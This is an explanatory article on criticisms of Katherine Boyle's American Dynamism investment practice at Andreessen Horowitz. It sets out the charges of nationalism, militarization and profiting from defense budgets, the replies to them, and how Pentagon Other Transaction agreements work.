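# Criticisms of Katherine Boyle's American Dynamism as techno-nationalism and militarization

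## What American Dynamism is and what Katherine Boyle argues

American Dynamism is an investment practice at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms in the world. It invests in young companies that the firm believes support the US national interest. Many of them build weapons, spacecraft or factories, while others work in policing, education or housing. The term also refers to a political argument that the country needs such companies and that engineers and investors should be proud to build them. Katherine Boyle, a general partner at a16z, wrote the argument's founding statement in January 2022 and has advocated for it since.

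### Boyle's career and the growth of the practice

Before becoming an investor, Boyle wrote about culture for The Washington Post's Style section from 2010 to early 2014. She says in Acquired's *Investing in American Dynamism (with Katherine Boyle)* (2022), a podcast interview, that she left because she expected the paper to fire her. Staff feared bankruptcy, and colleagues were leaving. She went to Stanford's business school, worked at the venture firm Founders Fund and became a partner at another, General Catalyst. There she invested in the earliest round of Anduril Industries, a maker of military drones and surveillance systems, according to StepStone Group's *Katherine Boyle*, a speaker biography. Defense was deeply unpopular in San Francisco then, and she counts Anduril among her clearest investments.

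a16z announced her hiring in October 2021. The partner David Ulevitch (2021), in *Katherine Boyle*, wrote that several people at the firm had spent the last few years looking for investments that promote "American dynamism", by which he meant defense, national security and public safety, plus the "slow sectors" of housing, education and healthcare. The firm's current biography of her, a16z's *Katherine Boyle*, credits her with coining the term. Whoever found the phrase, the interest was in the firm before she was. The formal launch came on January 14, 2022, when Ulevitch and Boyle (2022), in *Investing in American Dynamism*, named Anduril, the drone makers Shield AI and Skydio, the license-plate camera company Flock Safety and the vehicle-sensor company Samsara as existing holdings.

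The way venture capital works helps explain how the practice grew. A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and expects most of them to fail, so a few very large successes have to repay the whole fund. Ben Horowitz (2024) recalled in *New Funds, New Era* that when he and Marc Andreessen founded a16z in 2009, the accepted view was that only fifteen companies from any one year would ever reach $100 million in revenue, and that those fifteen would produce almost all of the industry's returns. Venture investors therefore look for companies that could become enormous, not ones that are merely useful and sound.

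In May 2023, Boyle and Ulevitch's *It's Time to Build For America* (2023) committed $500 million to early-stage companies and promised more from Andreessen Horowitz's $5 billion growth fund as those companies matured. In April 2024, Horowitz announced $600 million for American Dynamism out of $7.2 billion raised across the firm. In January 2026, Horowitz's *Why Are We Here?* (2026) announced another $1.176 billion out of a little over $15 billion. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) listed the $1.176 billion as "American Dynamism Fund 2".

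Liz Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind*, gave a larger figure, a single fund of $1.776 billion, and called the number carefully chosen, since 1776 was the year of the Declaration of Independence. a16z's own announcements show no single fund of that size. But its $600 million and $1.176 billion funds add up to exactly that amount, so the figure is almost certainly their combined total, and a16z may well have sized the second fund to reach it. The dedicated money nearly doubled from the first fund to the second, while its share of what the firm raised stayed at about 8 percent. These figures leave out whatever the growth fund invests in the same companies.

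### What counts as an investment

a16z defines the category by the national interest, which could cover almost anything. The working test is a company's relation to the state. On the practice's own page, a16z's *America is Building again*, the firm says that its companies view government as a customer, a competitor or a key stakeholder. Emma Green, who profiled Boyle for The New Yorker in 2025, illustrated the test with two companies that Elon Musk runs. American Dynamism invests in SpaceX, which has large contracts with NASA and the Pentagon. It would not invest in Tesla, which mostly sells cars to consumers. Both companies build hardware in American factories, so manufacturing alone doesn't qualify a business.

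The line is less clear than the example suggests. Governments also regulate cars heavily, and the launch announcement listed transportation and manufacturing among the practice's fields. In 2023 Boyle and Ulevitch wrote that American Dynamism was not a "sector" and that they looked for companies doing anything they believed would help the country. They cited Propel, whose software helps people on government assistance use their benefits.

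In practice, the money leans toward defense and space, as Green found. Two of the companies show the range. Castelion is developing long-range hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and promises to make them more cheaply than traditional weapons. Hadrian runs automated factories that make precision parts, such as engine nozzles and fuselage sections, for rocket and defense companies, but it makes no weapons itself. Its founder, Chris Power, moved to the United States from Australia and first raised a small private equity fund to buy existing machine shops whose owners were retiring with nobody to take over. He concluded that new software could not save the old shops, returned his investors' money and started building new ones. Boyle told Acquired that Hadrian was the practice's first formal investment, and she emphasized the machinists it would train as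 much as the parts it would make.

That emphasis belongs to a side of her thinking that has little to do with war. In a 2022 email interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, published on Noahpinion as *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*, she said that housing, education and healthcare had become ruinously expensive while everything exposed to technology and competition had become cheaper. Her grandfather left school after eighth grade and drove a truck in northern Florida. Some long-haul drivers now start on six-figure salaries, she said, but in much of America even that won't buy a family house near decent schools. She called these regulated and subsidized sectors "in some ways the real focus" of the practice's investing. The focus has since shifted, and her current a16z biography describes the practice as backing aerospace, defense, manufacturing and critical infrastructure, though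 the practice's own page still lists education and housing.

### The argument

Boyle told a defense investors' conference in Washington on November 15, 2023, that a strong America means a safer and more civilized world. She asserted this premise more than she defended it, saying that America stands for the order it and its allies want and that people should not be afraid to say so. Most of the speech, which The Free Press later used as the basis for an article, lists ways the country could lose a war without a shot fired. Americans could stop innovating and leave the lead to China, treat people who build things with suspicion, become indifferent to fentanyl deaths, let TikTok take teenagers' attention, or lose faith in religion, family and the flag. She said that if America loses, it will be because Americans doubt that building missiles and drone swarms is noble, not because they don't know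 how to build them. Her idea of strength therefore includes national morale as well as arms.

She added that technology is the backbone of that order. Boyle (2025) developed the point two years later in *The Right to Bear Technology*, writing that technology "by its very nature, is force". In her comparison of the First and Second Amendments to the US Constitution, free speech is what the country stands for, and arms are how it enforces that. Her evidence is the history of Silicon Valley. The aircraft and missile maker Lockheed moved to Sunnyvale in 1956, and by 1960 it employed six times as many people there as Hewlett-Packard. In 1965 the Defense Department bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits, a figure she takes from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*. She concludes that technology companies owe the nation a duty, one that many of them shirked in the years after September 11.

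The history is good evidence that military orders built the early chip industry. The duty is a separate, moral claim that depends on the premise about American power. In the same essay, Boyle says that technology is "not a moral good", but that people should use it for good ends.

If strength depends on technology, the way the military buys it matters, and Boyle thinks that system fails. The Pentagon usually decides years ahead what it needs, asks Congress for the money and hires a contractor to develop and build it. A weapon with its own continuing line in the budget is a "program of record", and the company that holds the production contract can expect orders for years. Small research grants are easier to win but carry no promise of a later order. Officials have quicker routes, such as the Other Transaction agreement, which is exempt from many ordinary contracting rules. Still, a large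 share of contract spending goes to a handful of big companies known as primes, such as Lockheed Martin.

Boyle told Noahpinion how the primes came to dominate. Defense companies feared budget cuts after the Berlin Wall fell, and by 1996 about half of them had merged or gone out of business. According to a report she cites, another 17,000 companies left the business or sold themselves between 2001 and 2015. She says the survivors spend little on research and would rather buy companies that hold contracts than companies with good technology. She also says officials have no reason to take a chance on a newcomer, because nobody gets promoted for working with a startup. When defense leaders told her, as they liked to, that they had funded 2,500 technology companies through small-business grants, she answered that she could not think of 25 on their way to becoming major defense companies. She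 wanted the Pentagon to pick a few winners and give them production contracts. As an investor in the likely winners, she has an obvious stake in that advice, though the gap she describes between a research grant and a production order is real.

Smith asked whether venture capitalists would lobby Congress to change the rules. Boyle rejected the word "lobby" and said her side wanted to "educate" officials about how startups work. She said the law already required the Pentagon to prefer commercial technology, and that the problem was culture. She also warned that private money and the best software engineers would go elsewhere unless startups got real production contracts within eighteen months. She had given a similar warning in late 2021, and in the 2023 speech she said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made it moot within months. But she set the eighteen-month deadline after the invasion,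 so the war did not end her worry as quickly as the speech suggests.

*Building American Dynamism* (Boyle, 2022) argues that startups should do better than government because of incentives and talent. In Boyle's account, professional investors make money only if a company succeeds, so they watch results more closely than officials whose pay doesn't depend on them, and young people who would once have gone into public service now found companies. She compares the roughly $1 trillion that went into American venture-backed companies over two decades with $6 trillion for the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan, and attributes the difference in outcomes to incentives. That comparison is weak evidence, since a war and a portfolio of software companies have different goals. The falling cost of rocket launches is a much better example, because private companies and a government agency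 were working on the same problem.

Boyle roughly believes that the state is a poor builder but an essential buyer, which is why so much of her argument is about procurement. This view reconciles two claims that can look inconsistent. In 2022 she argued that government can't build, but her 2025 history of Silicon Valley says that the great inventions of the last century "would have rotted away in academic labs" without government as a customer.

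Boyle's last claim is that investing this way is both morally right and profitable. She rejects any suggestion that it is charity. She told Noahpinion that American Dynamism is not impact investing, because impact funds allow for different returns and so need different investors. In the 2023 speech, she called the practice a strategy and said her firm was in the business of "value creation". Green described the name as a claim that building things to make America stronger is good "both morally and financially".

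The financial half is a prediction that Boyle admits is demanding. Venture investors call the early period when a fund shows losses, before any of its companies pay off, the J-curve. Boyle told Acquired that companies that make physical things go deeper into this curve and often look poor when they first seek serious money. SpaceX lost three rockets before the fourth one worked, and for ten years people doubted that its investors would see a return. In exchange, she expects less competition later, because the supply of aerospace engineers is limited and the best company tends to attract them. Ulevitch gave a newer reason in his interview with Hoffman, saying that automated factories running at high volume can earn the wide profit margins that investors used to expect only from software. SpaceX shows that such a bet can pay off hugely, but one company isn't enough to show that such bets usually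 do, and a16z raised its first dedicated American Dynamism fund only in 2024.

### Boyle, the practice and the industry

Critics of American Dynamism often conflate Boyle, a16z's practice and the defense technology industry. Anduril shows how easy they are to confuse. Boyle backed the company while she was at General Catalyst. a16z's *The Machine Age Fund* dates the firm's first investment in Anduril to 2019, two years before it hired her. Anduril's own executives decide what to build and whom to sell it to, so objections to its weapons apply first to Anduril. a16z is responsible for financing the company, and Boyle for backing it early and praising it since.

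Boyle's formal powers are narrower than her public role. She is a director of Hadrian and of two space companies, Apex and Northwood, so she has a vote on their boards. At Castelion, and at Saronic, which builds unmanned boats, she is only an observer, and observers normally attend without voting. The practice also has other leaders. Ulevitch sits on the board of Flock Safety, and in March 2026 Hoffman described him as the partner who runs the fund, but the practice's page at a16z lists only Boyle and Connor Love as general partners. Andreessen and Horowitz rank above them and speak for a firm with far larger interests than defense. Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that a16z's mission starts with winning in AI and crypto, and the firm's positions on AI policy should be attributed to him and Andreessen.

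The industry extends beyond a16z's portfolio. Boyle's founding essay describes a movement, so it names Palantir, which sells data software to intelligence agencies, and the rocket company Blue Origin alongside a16z's holdings. SpaceX and Palantir were both more than fifteen years old when she published the essay, and by her own account other venture firms had already put billions into defense startups. She did hope to influence what came next. She told Noahpinion that if a16z did its job, every venture firm would one day have its own American Dynamism practice.

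## The charge of nationalism and militarization, and the replies

Other venture firms did start copying the practice, as Boyle had hoped. Julia Black profiled her in The New York Times' *The Tech Right Gets Its Own Phyllis Schlafly* (2025), whose title refers to the activist who led the conservative campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment in the 1970s. Black described "a crop of copycat funds across the industry", in a passage that AlterNet's *Right-wing techqueen launches 'moral crusade' to connect with 'MAGA land'* reproduces. She also quoted Gil Duran, a journalist who writes the newsletter The Nerd Reich, who called American Dynamism "an idolatry of wealth, nationalism and weaponry" that passes itself off as a moral crusade and compared it to "a Silicon Valley pitch-deck version of Christian nationalism".

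Idolatry means worshipping what ought only to serve, which outsiders cannot easily test. On the day the profile appeared, Duran repeated an easier complaint to check in *Andreessen VC Pushes ‘American Dynamism’ Agenda*, writing that Boyle defines government as an enemy of the family yet invests in high-tech weapons for the government.

### Family, state and weapons

The complaint goes back to a keynote Boyle gave on February 24, 2025, at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Duran quoted long passages of it in The Nerd Reich's *Tech Elites vs. Government*. "All of history is a war between the family and the state," Boyle said, and she argued that the state had been winning for decades. In her account, industry had pulled mothers and fathers out of the home, and two world wars had destroyed millions of families. She said the Soviet Union removed Christian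 imagery because the Holy Family stands at the heart of the Church, and she described the crucifixion as a mother watching the state kill her son. She concluded that the technology industry could ally either with the family or with the state, as she believes the big platforms did when they took part in censorship during Covid.

Duran took this to mean that all governments are bad and that technology companies should govern instead. Boyle's words somewhat support the first claim, since she makes no exception for democracies in her sentence about all of history. But she also called "authoritarianism" the family's greatest enemy, and in a passage that Mother Jones (2026) quotes, she described the threat as "a censorious and authoritarian state". She switches between the state and the authoritarian state without marking the difference. Duran is right to object to that, but he then treats the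 broadest reading as the only one.

The second half of Duran's reading has no basis in the passages he quotes. Boyle proposed more remote work, AI tutors for every child, and an online culture that gives motherhood higher status, all of which are much milder than rule by companies. Duran does better on the history. He points out that factory owners put parents to work and that democratic governments responded with child labor laws and social insurance.

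A person can consistently distrust government and sell it weapons. Many conservatives want a state that defends the country and otherwise leaves households alone. Boyle's position is awkward because she also says in the speech that "states grow stronger in war while families are literally destroyed". If war strengthens the state at the family's expense, then arming the state needs further justification. The police technology in a16z's portfolio is even harder to reconcile with the speech, since governments use Flock Safety's cameras at home, on the families Boyle wants to protect. She also can't separate the speech from her investing. According to *Tech and the Family* (2025), The Dynamist's summary of a podcast she joined that April, she says that American Dynamism should empower the family rather than centralize state control.

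Boyle had already defended the weapons four months before the speech, when she was asked about the ethics of investing in them at a Fortune conference in October 2024. Mathews (2024) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz defense tech investor Katherine Boyle says ‘Ukraine changed everything’* that she replied that new technology makes American forces more precise and so less dangerous to civilians. Later in the discussion she emphasized deterrence, saying the aim was to prevent the next war or, failing that, to make it as short or as precise as possible.

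That answers the moral objection. If weapons prevent wars, and wars destroy families, an investor can distrust the state and still arm it. But the answer depends on how governments behave once they have the weapons. A precise missile spares civilians only if the people choosing the target want to spare them, and a rival may respond to a military buildup with one of its own. Mathews reports no evidence from Boyle on either point.

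A year later, Boyle also argued for quantity. In a16z's *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, a November 2025 conversation with Ulevitch, Andreessen and Horowitz, she called for drones cheap enough for an army to lose in large numbers. Cheap drones can also be accurate, but her argument was about cost and production and did not mention civilians. The arguments about deterrence and precision also don't apply to police cameras.

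### Which state she distrusts

Boyle's ties to the Trump administration complicate her attack on the state. Her published speech, as excerpted in RealClearBooks' *The Great Tech-Family Alliance* (2025), opens with praise for Trump's inaugural address and relief that Washington was celebrating technology again after "years of denigration". Three weeks after she delivered it, Vice President JD Vance opened a16z's American Dynamism Summit. Mathews (2025) reported in *JD Vance has a message for Silicon Valley* that Vance called Andreessen, Horowitz and Boyle by their first names and pledged to support the entrepreneurs in the room. According to Green, the audience included members of Congress and Defense Department officials, and the crowd gave Vance a standing ovation.

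Boyle and Vance were friends before he took office. She met him when he worked at Mithril Capital, another venture firm, and hosted a release party for his 2016 memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*, according to Wikipedia's article on her. Black called her "one of the tech world's most reliable conduits to the Trump administration". Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, told Black that Boyle's approach was "really appealing to MAGA land" and gave it a link to the technology industry.

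In 2026 Duran restated his charge to Mother Jones. He found it bizarre to call the state the family's enemy when American Dynamism is "all about partnering with an authoritarian government", meaning the Trump administration. Boyle did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This version of the charge depends on a judgment about the administration that she clearly doesn't share. Still, her distrust of the state seems to depend a good deal on who is running it. The New Yorker's summary of Green's profile suggests that Boyle reconciles defending the family with partnering with the government by treating building things for America, including weapons, as pro-family in itself.

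The comparison with Christian nationalism fits Boyle's language better than her program. Christian nationalists generally want the government to uphold the nation's Christian character. Boyle talks about faith and the Holy Family, but in her speech she called on technology companies and the wider culture more than on the government.

Some of the most damaging criticism came from conservatives, whom the speech was meant to win over. In *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*, published in The New Atlantis, Christine Rosen called the contrast between family and state "an artful dodge", because the pressure on American families comes largely from an unregulated market in technology. Her example was a16z itself, which in 2020 invested $150 million in Roblox, a gaming platform where almost half of the users were 13 or younger. She also noted that the average seller on Etsy, one of Boyle's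 models for working mothers, makes less than $3,000 a year there. A year later, *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, in the same journal, declared the alliance dead. It called Boyle's hostility to government somewhat dated and took up the rival idea, from Palantir's leaders, that technology should serve the national interest. It concluded that in practice the phrase had mostly given the industry "a blank check" to pursue its own priorities.

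### Whether defense technology revives industry

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's technology companies should serve its power and its rivalry with other states. Its American advocates also promise that it will bring factories back. Susannah Glickman disputes that promise. She is a historian at Stony Brook University who studies the political economy of computation (Manes, Glickman and Patja, 2025, *The Defense Tech Paradox, with Susannah Glickman*). Her objection does not depend on whether the weapons are morally justified.

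Glickman (2025), in *The War Over Defense Tech*, argues that firms such as Palantir and Anduril call for an industrial revival while supporting politicians who dismantle the industrial policy needed to achieve one. Industrial policy is the government's planning, funding and protection of chosen industries. Most of her case is historical, beginning with the world wars. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, describes that period as an age of founders such as Howard Hughes, while Glickman credits a new kind of state. The Second World War took up 57 percent of national income, and the federal Defense Plant Corporation built about 30 percent of the plant capacity that mobilization depended on. During the Cold War, Pentagon contracts turned the chip maker Fairchild into a major company.

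In the 1970s and 1980s, a newly organized right attacked all government planning, while Japanese firms were overtaking American ones in memory chips. American chip companies kept their government support by saying little about it. They credited their recovery to entrepreneurs and to Moore's Law, the regular improvement of chips. Meanwhile, the Reagan administration gave them tax incentives and antitrust relief and pressed Japan to open 20 percent of its chip market to foreign makers. The defense mergers that Boyle describes came as military procurement fell by 60 percent between 1989 and 1997, and the merged companies began to focus on their share price. Lockheed Martin closed a quarter of its plants and laid off 100,000 workers.

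Startups filled the gap this left, again with public help. Norm Augustine, who had led Lockheed Martin's mergers, helped the CIA found In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture fund that steers young companies toward government contracts. Glickman says In-Q-Tel assured the success of Palantir, Anduril and Skydio. The Obama administration then opened a Pentagon office to bring in Silicon Valley firms, and later administrations expanded those firms' contracts. Unlike the chip makers, who had played down their dependence on government, the new companies talk openly of a strong state. Yet they back an administration that has cut federal research, curtailed the Pentagon's testing of new weapons and attacked the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes domestic chip factories.

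Glickman doesn't name Boyle or American Dynamism. She mentions Andreessen, who urged Defense Secretary James Mattis at a 2017 dinner to support the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, and a 2024 event that "Andreessen's VC firm" organized. Her argument applies to the practice mainly through its companies, since a16z holds stakes in Anduril and Skydio.

Part of the charge doesn't apply to Boyle, because she acknowledges what technology owes to government. She has written that the great inventions of the last century needed government as a customer. In the November 2025 conversation, Horowitz likewise traced the chip industry to the race to the moon, when the government promised to buy any chip that met its specifications. They disagree with Glickman about how much the government did beyond buying. Andreessen traced the five-year plan to Stalin, Boyle called Pentagon procurement "Soviet style",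 and Horowitz attributed the taste for central control to "some kind of brain defect". But the government also built factories and negotiated market shares, so the history supports Glickman on this point.

Her claim that venture-funded defense firms lack expertise in building things is less convincing, since the industry includes SpaceX. Her evidence from Ukraine is better. American drones, including Skydio's, fell short of expectations there, and Ukrainian fighters tended to prefer cheaper Chinese and homegrown ones. Boyle's own account of the war supports this. Boyle said that Chinese suppliers had built up their capacity by selling to both sides, while American industry had not.

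Glickman's evidence that the companies are helping to dismantle the state is weaker. It consists mostly of their support for the administration and their failure to protest its cuts. Even so, the a16z partners had an obvious opportunity to comment on those cuts in a long conversation about bringing manufacturing home, and none of them mentioned federal research or the CHIPS Act.

### From the Maven protest to open weapons work

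In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone images. They wrote, "Google should not be in the business of war." Some resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* describes how quickly the industry then turned to military work. Google quietly resumed its own, and in 2021 it agreed to a cloud computing contract with the Israeli military. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in early 2024. That August Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that helped launch Airbnb and Reddit, backed its first weapons company, a maker of anti-ship missiles whose cofounder had the one-line biography "Missiles are cool." In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons.

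Fang objects to the moral language that now accompanies military work in Silicon Valley, though he doesn't claim the work itself is new. He allows that the patriotism may be genuine but calls it self-serving, because consumer apps had become a crowded market and defense budgets offered a new one. He also sees a double standard when technology leaders say America must stay ahead so that autocrats cannot use technology for oppression, while Palantir builds surveillance tools for mass deportation at home.

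Boyle has a reason for the moral language. At the Fortune conference she said that Russia and China can order their best engineers to work on weapons, while the United States has to persuade its own. She recalled people laughing her out of rooms when she asked whether companies sold to the Defense Department, and she said that Ukraine had changed how young people saw such work. One company had told the firm that "Xi Jinping is setting our product strategy". This explains why a democracy that wants weapons needs to praise the people who make them, but whether they deserve the praise depends on what the weapons do.

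The fullest reply to the cultural objection came in the November 2025 conversation, where Andreessen said that Silicon Valley was returning to its original values. He and Horowitz sold software to the Pentagon in the 1990s, when they ran the browser company Netscape, and both held top secret clearances. Fang agrees about the origins and adds that Lockheed was once the largest employer in Santa Clara County. But he also describes the students who protested against that work during the Vietnam War and the hobbyists who wanted computers to serve individuals instead of armies. Both traditions have roots in Silicon Valley, so an appeal to its history doesn't settle which one it should follow.

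Horowitz replied that friends were risking their lives as soldiers and that the objectors would deny them the best and safest equipment: "And that's your moral position?" This is a good answer to anyone who would refuse every sale to the military, but it doesn't address the Maven employees' worry about what their own work would help to do. Good equipment protects a soldier regardless of whom he is fighting or why. Ulevitch extended the argument to the police, saying that they too deserve the best technology, even in the eyes of people who don't support them. But people who fear surveillance have more reason to object if the technology makes it more effective.

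Andreessen dismissed many of the opposing arguments as "emotional in nature and very thinly substantive", after warning that he would be "totally unfair". His evidence was a story from around 2017. Employees of a San Francisco company were furious that the immigration agency ICE used its services, so the chief executive invited a former Obama administration border official to explain the work, and three people came. The story has little to do with weapons, and the low turnout shows that the staff didn't want to hear the talk, not that their objections lacked substance.

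Earlier in the same conversation, Andreessen raised a serious objection when he asked whether anyone could trust "the system that took us into Iraq". He said people could reasonably distrust it, though he didn't, and turned to whether America is on the whole a force for good. That is the right question to ask about Boyle's premise, but someone who believes America is a force for good can still refuse to help with a particular war.

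Horowitz came closer to answering the charge of nationalism. He said the United States, with $38 trillion of debt, can no longer defend everyone, so its allies need the same technology to defend themselves. He added that a larger market improves the companies' economics. The practice is therefore less narrowly American than its name suggests, though his reasoning also supports Fang's point that patriotism and profit are intertwined.

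The partners take the industry's shift as a sign that people came to see defense work differently. Glickman argues instead that employers used the threat of AI to shrink the pool of technology jobs, so workers lost the leverage to object. Neither side offers much evidence about what employees now believe, but the 2026 employee letter on military AI suggests that Andreessen was wrong to call the argument "just over".

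Boyle attributed the old hostility to a lack of contact with people in uniform. In Washington she saw them on the metro every day, while in Silicon Valley "you could go a decade" without seeing one. She named no critic in the conversation. The moderator, Erik Torenberg, brought up Paul Graham, a cofounder of Y Combinator who had criticized Palantir, and dismissed the criticism as an insult from the 2010s.

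Boyle appears never to have answered Duran, Glickman or Fang by name. After her 2025 speech, Ari Schulman, the editor of The New Atlantis, challenged her on stage. He pointed out that social conservatives had usually seen technology, not the state, as the villain, and asked whether she thought they had been wrong. According to The New Atlantis, she replied that critics worried too much about digital technology and should worry more about biological innovation, which she said came from the biotech industry and not from Silicon Valley.

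## The charge of profiting from defense budgets, and the replies

Boyle has always said that American Dynamism should make money, but her critics object to where the money comes from. A weapons company usually repays its investors only if governments buy from it, so a16z gains when the Pentagon spends more on new technology, and the firm has the wealth and access to press for higher spending.

### From a fund to a budget

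A calculation with assumed returns and stakes shows how much government business a16z's two American Dynamism funds might need. The funds total $1.776 billion. If they aim to return three times that, or about $5.3 billion, and own 10 percent of each company when they sell, the companies must be worth about $53 billion in total. At a price of ten times yearly sales, those companies need about $5.3 billion in sales a year, much of it from governments. Three times is the low end of the usual venture target, which Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, puts at three to five times (Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*).

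The Pentagon could supply that much without a larger budget. It has nearly $1 trillion a year, and the five largest prime contractors share well over $100 billion of it. a16z's companies could reach the target by taking about 5 percent of those contractors' business, or less if they also sell to private customers and allied governments.

Other investors are making the same bet as a16z. Venture investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures in *The rise of the military-technology complex*, a July 2026 investigation by Bernice Yeung for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. To triple the money they invested in 2025, investors would need to get back $147 billion. If they together own half of these companies, the same assumptions imply about $29 billion in yearly sales, and four or five years of investing at that rate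 would require roughly as much revenue as the big primes now receive. The defense revenue needed could be much lower, since many of the companies also have civilian customers. The government has no obligation to buy enough to meet investors' targets, but investors lose money if it doesn't, so they have a strong reason to try to secure those orders.

Michael Brenes and William Hartung predicted in 2024 that the budget would grow to fund both groups. Their Quincy Institute brief, *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, notes that the armed services and Congress protect existing weapons programs because of the jobs and profits attached to them. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, had said she could pay for Replicator, a new program of cheap drones, mostly by moving existing funds. The Pentagon asked for just under $850 billion for 2025 and now has nearly $1 trillion.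 The increase fits the prediction, but wars and rivalry with China also push budgets up, so it is weak evidence of investors' influence.

Anduril's valuation has reached $61 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* (2026). That is more than the illustration requires of a whole portfolio. Anduril's federal funding since Trump returned to office was about $1.25 billion, up from roughly $760 million in a comparable earlier period, according to Raw Story's *'Here to raid the cupboards?'* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian investigation. Anyone buying in at $61 billion expects that funding to grow many times over. A $20 billion agreement with the Army explains some of the confidence.

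### Speed, scale and military norms

Schwarz argues that this need for growth changes the military as well as its suppliers. About 6 percent of venture deals produce 60 percent of the returns, so the few winners may have to multiply their investors' money 50 or 100 times in about a decade. That used to be nearly impossible in defense. The Pentagon often took eighteen to twenty-four months to finalize a contract, while startups go back to investors every twelve to eighteen months. Selling the company to a prime contractor didn't help much, because such sales typically brought a multiple of one or two, compared with ten or fifteen for software.

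In Schwarz's account, investors therefore set out to change their customer, the Pentagon. They lobbied, hired former officials and repeatedly said it was too slow for a war with China that might come soon. She notes that such a warning only has to be plausible, because investors may have sold their shares before anyone learns whether the war came or the weapons worked.

a16z supplies some of her examples. It spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023, though that sum covers all its interests and not defense alone. Ulevitch cowrote an article that year about reengineering "the Pentagon's DNA". At the firm's American Dynamism summit in early 2024, Hicks closed her keynote by agreeing that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", as long as nobody broke the law or the Constitution. Her hosts pressed her repeatedly on procurement, and she answered that it needed fundamental reform.

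Schwarz expects harm to follow. She thinks the military may field unreliable AI that kills civilians, spend less on things that would serve it better, and come to regard surveillance of other countries as normal. She also argues that nothing makes a defense market grow as fast as war, or at least readiness for it.

Schwarz documents the change in procurement well, but her argument that it affects how soldiers fight rests mostly on resemblances, such as Pentagon reports that recommend risk-taking in language close to that of a Silicon Valley bestseller. Officials can borrow a slogan without lowering the standard for firing a weapon, and she gives no example of a rushed, venture-backed weapon that killed the wrong people. She also treats lawsuits by SpaceX and Palantir as tools of disruption, but both companies sued because they said the military had shut them out of bidding. The Air Force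 opened its launch contracts to competition after SpaceX sued, and Palantir won its case. These suits are better evidence for the startups' complaint than for hers. Schwarz also concedes that defense might benefit from more agility.

### Miracle weapons

Brenes and Hartung describe Boyle and Ulevitch as near-evangelists for private money in weapons, citing their May 2023 op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, "Venture capitalists should bet on America". In it, Boyle and Ulevitch called many government efforts to fund new technology unnecessary, because venture capital is "better able to assess talent and risk". They also celebrated that SpaceX and Anduril had completed the two largest venture fundraisings of the past year. Brenes and Hartung say "America" here means American arms companies. That reading is too narrow, since the American Dynamism practice also backs Propel, but it is understandable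 given the two companies the op-ed celebrates.

They counter that confidence with a history of "miracle weapons". In Vietnam, the Pentagon scattered sensors through the jungle to find enemy fighters, and General William Westmoreland expected them to change warfare as much as the helicopter or the tank had. The North Vietnamese responded with decoys and fake bridges. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target, but Congress's auditors found that destroying each target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. Precision strikes and drones then failed to defeat the Taliban in twenty years.

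These cases show that better weapons don't make up for a bad strategy and that officials and contractors oversell them, but not that new weapons make no difference. Iraq's army lost Kuwait within six weeks, even if the bombs were less precise than advertised, and even a military with little chance of winning would want better drones.

On current weapons, the brief relies on Wall Street Journal reporting that most small American startup drones had failed in Ukraine because they were expensive, glitchy and hard to repair. Glickman also cites this weakness. The reporting dates from 2024 or earlier, and drone makers revise their designs constantly, so it is weak evidence about what the same companies sell now. The brief also includes a better example for a16z's side, SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which kept the Ukrainian military connected to the internet.

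The 2026 war with Iran provides newer evidence of use. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first week, with Palantir's Maven system helping to pick them out, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* (2026). Maven grew out of the project that Google's employees had protested against. The number shows that commanders rely on the software and that it works fast, but not how many of the targets were the right ones, which matters most to Boyle's claim that new technology spares civilians. Palantir is also not one of a16z's companies, so the result is at best indirect evidence about the practice.

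Brenes and Hartung want Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a nonpartisan body that advised it on technology until 1995, to check startups' promises independently. They would also make venture-backed defense companies disclose their investors, because foreign money could end up supporting American weapons and a16z was then discussing a partnership in a $40 billion Saudi AI fund. Neither proposal would stop the Pentagon from buying quickly. Independent testing would even help a16z's companies if their products are as good as the firm says.

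### How an Other Transaction agreement works

The disagreement about oversight is clearest in the Other Transaction agreement, the purchasing route that startups prefer. NASA first used these agreements in the 1950s. They are exempt from the standard contracting regulations and the law that requires competition for contracts, and the government and the company can negotiate every term, including who owns the software and data.

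The Bulletin explains how a company now gets from a pitch to mass production. The Pentagon describes a problem in a public call known as a Commercial Solutions Opening. Companies respond with short papers, slides or videos, and officials judge each idea on its merits instead of scoring it against fixed criteria. They can choose several companies and pay each to build a prototype. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give that company a production agreement without another round of bidding, because it counts the original call as the competition.

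Congress added that last step in a short amendment to the 2016 defense bill. It matters because many startups used to fail between a working prototype and a large order, a gap the industry calls the "Valley of Death". A company using this route avoids much of the accounting that contractors normally use to justify their prices. Rejected competitors may have no clear way to challenge the award in court.

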